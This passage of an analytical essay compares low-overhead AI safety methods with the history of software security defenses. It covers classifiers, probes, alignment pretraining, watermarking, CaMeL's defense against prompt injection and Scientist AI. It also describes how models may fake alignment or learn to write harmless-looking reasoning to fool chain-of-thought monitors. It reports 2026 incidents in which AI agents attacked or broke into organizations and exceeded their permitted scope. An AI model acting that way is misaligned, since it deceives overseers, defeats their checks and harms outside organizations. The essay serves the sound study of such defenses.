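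These probes are a partial exception to the finding that developers make little use of interpretability in production. Anthropic says its probes build on its interpretability research. Developers have adopted a low-overhead tool that detects certain patterns inside a model, while a full explanation of how the model works remains a research goal. Control-flow integrity also first reached Windows in a simple, approximate form.

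### Adding good examples to the training data

Most safety training comes after a model has learned from a very large amount of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether that text affects how the model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than leading ones, and gave some of them additional artificial documents, about 1% of the training data, describing AI systems that behave well in difficult situations.

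The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between a good and a bad action. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the additional documents chose it 9% of the time. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the team had written no documents, so memorizing the scenarios doesn't fully explain the difference. The difference persisted after ordinary safety training. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well, so a developer could try this on an existing model.

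Tice and colleagues call the safety tax minimal because average scores on seven standard tests fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. But the model that received the documents throughout training lost 11 points on each of two reasoning tests. A company whose customers compare models by a few points might not accept that loss. The team did not have the resources to repeat the training runs, so some of the loss may be due to chance. The method is easy to add, but the experiments don't show whether it works on leading models or outside multiple-choice questions.

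### A watermark that one company used and another withheld

Text watermarking shows that a method can take little compute to run and still not be adopted. A language model usually has several plausible choices for the next word. A watermark uses a secret key to favor some of them slightly, and someone with the key can later detect the pattern.

Google uses a watermark called SynthID in Gemini. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, which found no significant difference in users' ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. OpenAI also had a working text watermark, but *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Wall Street Journal, 2024) reports that the company had not released it, though it had been ready for about a year. In an OpenAI survey,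 nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

OpenAI also worried that the watermark could harm people who write in a second language with ChatGPT's help, and that users could remove it by translating or rewording the text. Bengio and colleagues agree that people can often remove or alter watermarks. These objections are real, but the survey also points to a commercial problem, since the watermark benefits teachers and readers while OpenAI risks losing customers.

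Partial adoption helps much less with text watermarking than with stack canaries. If only one company watermarks its models' text, a student who wants to cheat can use another company's model.

### CaMeL separates instructions from data

AI agents use tools for tasks such as reading e-mail or editing files. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent follows them as though they came from the user. The Morris worm worked in a similar way, by getting a processor to run data from the network as code.

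CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, separates the user's instructions from untrusted data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its two models and the interpreter that connects them. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a project plan to the person named in some meeting notes:

1. A planning model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the person's address, fetches the plan and sends it.
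2. A second model reads the notes and returns the address. It can't use any tools.
3. The interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. CaMeL calls this record a capability. It travels with the data, much as the bounds travel with a pointer in CHERI's hardware.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the operator's security rules. One rule might allow the plan to go only to people who already have access to it.

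If an attacker has added instructions to the notes, the second model may return the attacker's address. But the notes can't add a step to the program, and the rule in step 4 stops the e-mail. An attacker could still falsify information that the rules don't cover, such as the contents of a summary.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of office tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% an unprotected agent completed. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it much more expensive to run than the classifiers. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of performance comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

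CaMeL leaves the underlying models unchanged, so the agent's developers have to do the redesign. They have to connect every tool to CaMeL's interpreter and write rules for each one, as OpenSSH's developers did for their monitor. A model company can't do this work for every customer, because the right rules depend on the customer's data.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, would require a new way of training the model. As Dung and Mai describe it, the system would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories and estimate how likely each is. Another would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if a theory with a 70% probability implies a 90% chance that a drug works, and the alternative, with a 30% probability, implies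 a 20% chance, the answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%.

A Scientist AI is designed to have no goals, in the hope that it will have no reason to deceive people or seek power. Its designers eventually want to train it from scratch. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, though this is their judgment, not a measured result. Developers might get some benefit sooner by using a Scientist AI to check an ordinary agent's actions.

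| Method | Added running cost | Refusals or lost performance | What has to change | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and adversarial training | None | Some harmless requests refused | Training that developers already do | Almost all leading models |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38 points more refusals | Separate models added | Versions guard Claude |
| Their successor | About 1% | 0.05% of queries flagged | Probe and classifier added | Tested on Claude traffic |
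| Probes in Gemini | Very low | Tuned to avoid false alarms | Probe added | In Gemini |
| Alignment pretraining | None | 2–4 points lower on average | About 1% more training data | Small research models |
| Text watermark | Low | No significant change in ratings | How the model chooses words | In Gemini, withheld by OpenAI |
| CaMeL | Nearly three times the tokens | 77% of tasks instead of 84% | The agent's design, rules for each tool | Benchmark tests |
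| Scientist AI | Unknown | Probably large | Training from scratch | Proposal |

### Do cheap methods fail together?

Developers often combine several imperfect methods in the hope that at least one will work. Dung and Mai explain that this may help less than it seems, because the methods may fail in the same cases. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail in one of every ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk stays at 10%.

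Even a limited overlap in failures removes most of the benefit of combining methods. Suppose all the methods fail together in 5% of cases, and in the remaining cases each fails independently 5.3% of the time. Each method alone then fails in about 10% of cases. Two methods together fail in about 5.3%, and ten in about 5.0%, so the last eight add almost nothing.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. They found that RLHF shares five of these with two other cheap methods, one that replaces human ratings with an AI's and one that uses a weaker model to train a stronger one. All three could fail if:

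- AI systems improve very suddenly or far beyond human level.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- What a model learned in training carries over badly to new situations.

Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these methods, which have a low safety tax, is risky. They also conclude that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses but a high safety tax. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger system on the results.

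The paper's summary table doesn't always match the text. According to the table, iterated amplification isn't prone to deception or to collusion between AI systems, but according to the text it may be prone to both. For Scientist AI, sudden improvement is marked as unclear in the table but described as a failure mode in the text. Representation engineering, which adjusts a model's activations to strengthen traits such as honesty, has two weaknesses in the table but only one in the paper's discussion.

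Going by the text, iterated amplification has four weaknesses, including a high safety tax, while representation engineering has two weaknesses and a low safety tax. So a low safety tax doesn't in itself make methods fail together. The three low-tax methods have so much in common because they all train the same kind of model by judging its answers. Dung and Mai give the same explanation.

Dung and Mai count a condition as a failure mode if it creates a "non-negligible chance" of failure, so two methods with the same failure mode might still fail on different occasions. Their analysis can't establish how often the two would fail together.

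It also leaves out monitoring, where there is some direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier were less alike than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. But both learned from the same kind of data, so both may miss attacks that the data doesn't cover.

In computer security, an information leak can defeat both stack canaries and address randomization, but not non-executable memory, which adds just as little overhead. AI developers may therefore be able to make their safety methods less likely to fail together by combining low-overhead methods that work in different ways, before they have to resort to a redesign.

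### What changed after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. In August, METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

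OpenAI and Anthropic reacted quickly, mostly by stopping work. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused any internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, that didn't meet its strengthened controls. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had also delayed its largest planned training run and spent two weeks without running the training that prepares models for release. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

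OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. On 20 September, an agent in training again went beyond its restrictions. OpenAI then paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests.

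After Spectre, Chrome's developers could soon replace their temporary fixes with site isolation. The AI companies had no comparable replacement nearly ready. CaMeL would not have been one, because it protects an agent from instructions planted by outsiders but assumes the planning model is trustworthy. The September incident suggests that the changes OpenAI made over the summer were not enough.

A pause also delays a company relative to its competitors. Semafor and Transformer reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. It still paused some work that summer, so an incident can lead a company to accept a delay that its policy no longer requires. In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the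 same. This arrangement could last longer than a pause, but both commitments are voluntary.

### How far the comparison with security goes

A few companies train the leading models, run them on their own servers and replace them often. They have more control over them than Apple has over the iPhone, since they don't have to wait for customers to install an update. Anthropic was using a version of its classifiers to guard Claude Opus 4 by May 2025, four months after publishing the method, while stack canaries took years to become a default anywhere.

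This doesn't apply to models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. So even if every leading company adopts a safeguard, open models with similar abilities may be available without it a year later, much as many routers never got Linux's default protections.

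The models that developers are trying to protect also keep changing. A canary works the same way in every program, but a probe depends on one model's activations, so developers have to train a new probe for each new model. People also start using models in new ways, as Google found with long prompts. Frequent retraining makes it easy to add a method, but each new model can also weaken a method that worked before.

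Some safety methods can become less reliable with use. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check this text for signs of harmful plans. But if a developer trains the model to pass the check, it may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and still misbehave. A C program doesn't adapt to a bounds checker this way. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so good test results may be weaker evidence of how a model will behave after release.

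Security engineers could define many of the errors they wanted to stop. For example, a write to byte 17 of a 16-byte buffer is always wrong. By contrast, a question about weaknesses in a country's defenses against biological attacks might come from someone who wants to fix or exploit them, and the text may be identical. Better engineering can make a classifier cheaper to run, but it can't remove this uncertainty about intent, so some wrongful refusals are likely to remain.

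### More defense papers or better translation?

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (May 2026) argued that researchers publish too many attacks on AI systems and too few defenses. Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 surveys and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In another 15 surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

Zhang blames the way researchers judge each other's work. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model, while a defense has to withstand many different attacks without making the model slower or less useful. Someone may also break the defense soon after publication.

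His count depends heavily on which surveys he included. Before he removed duplicates, the ratio of attack papers to defense papers was about 1.4 to 1. It falls to 1.1 to 1 without one survey that cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. It rises to 1.5 to 1 if we also leave out a survey of provable defenses, which cites far more defenses than attacks. Still, 11 of the 16 surveys cite more attacks than defenses, so the imbalance doesn't come from one survey alone.

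Zhang also presents the opposing view that the field mainly needs to turn existing defenses into products. On this view, many defenses go unused because they are slow, expensive or hard to integrate, and another paper won't change that. Companies may also use defenses they never publish. Zhang accepts that this is part of the problem, but replies that private engineering gives other researchers nothing to examine or build on.

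The history of software security mostly supports the case for translation, since defenses such as GCC's canaries spread only after someone had done that work. Anthropic's classifiers support it too, because most of their improvement between 2025 and 2026 came from making an existing idea cheaper to run. But Anthropic published that work, which supports Zhang's reply. University researchers would have struggled to do it, because they can't test a probe on Claude's activations or measure refusals in its real traffic.
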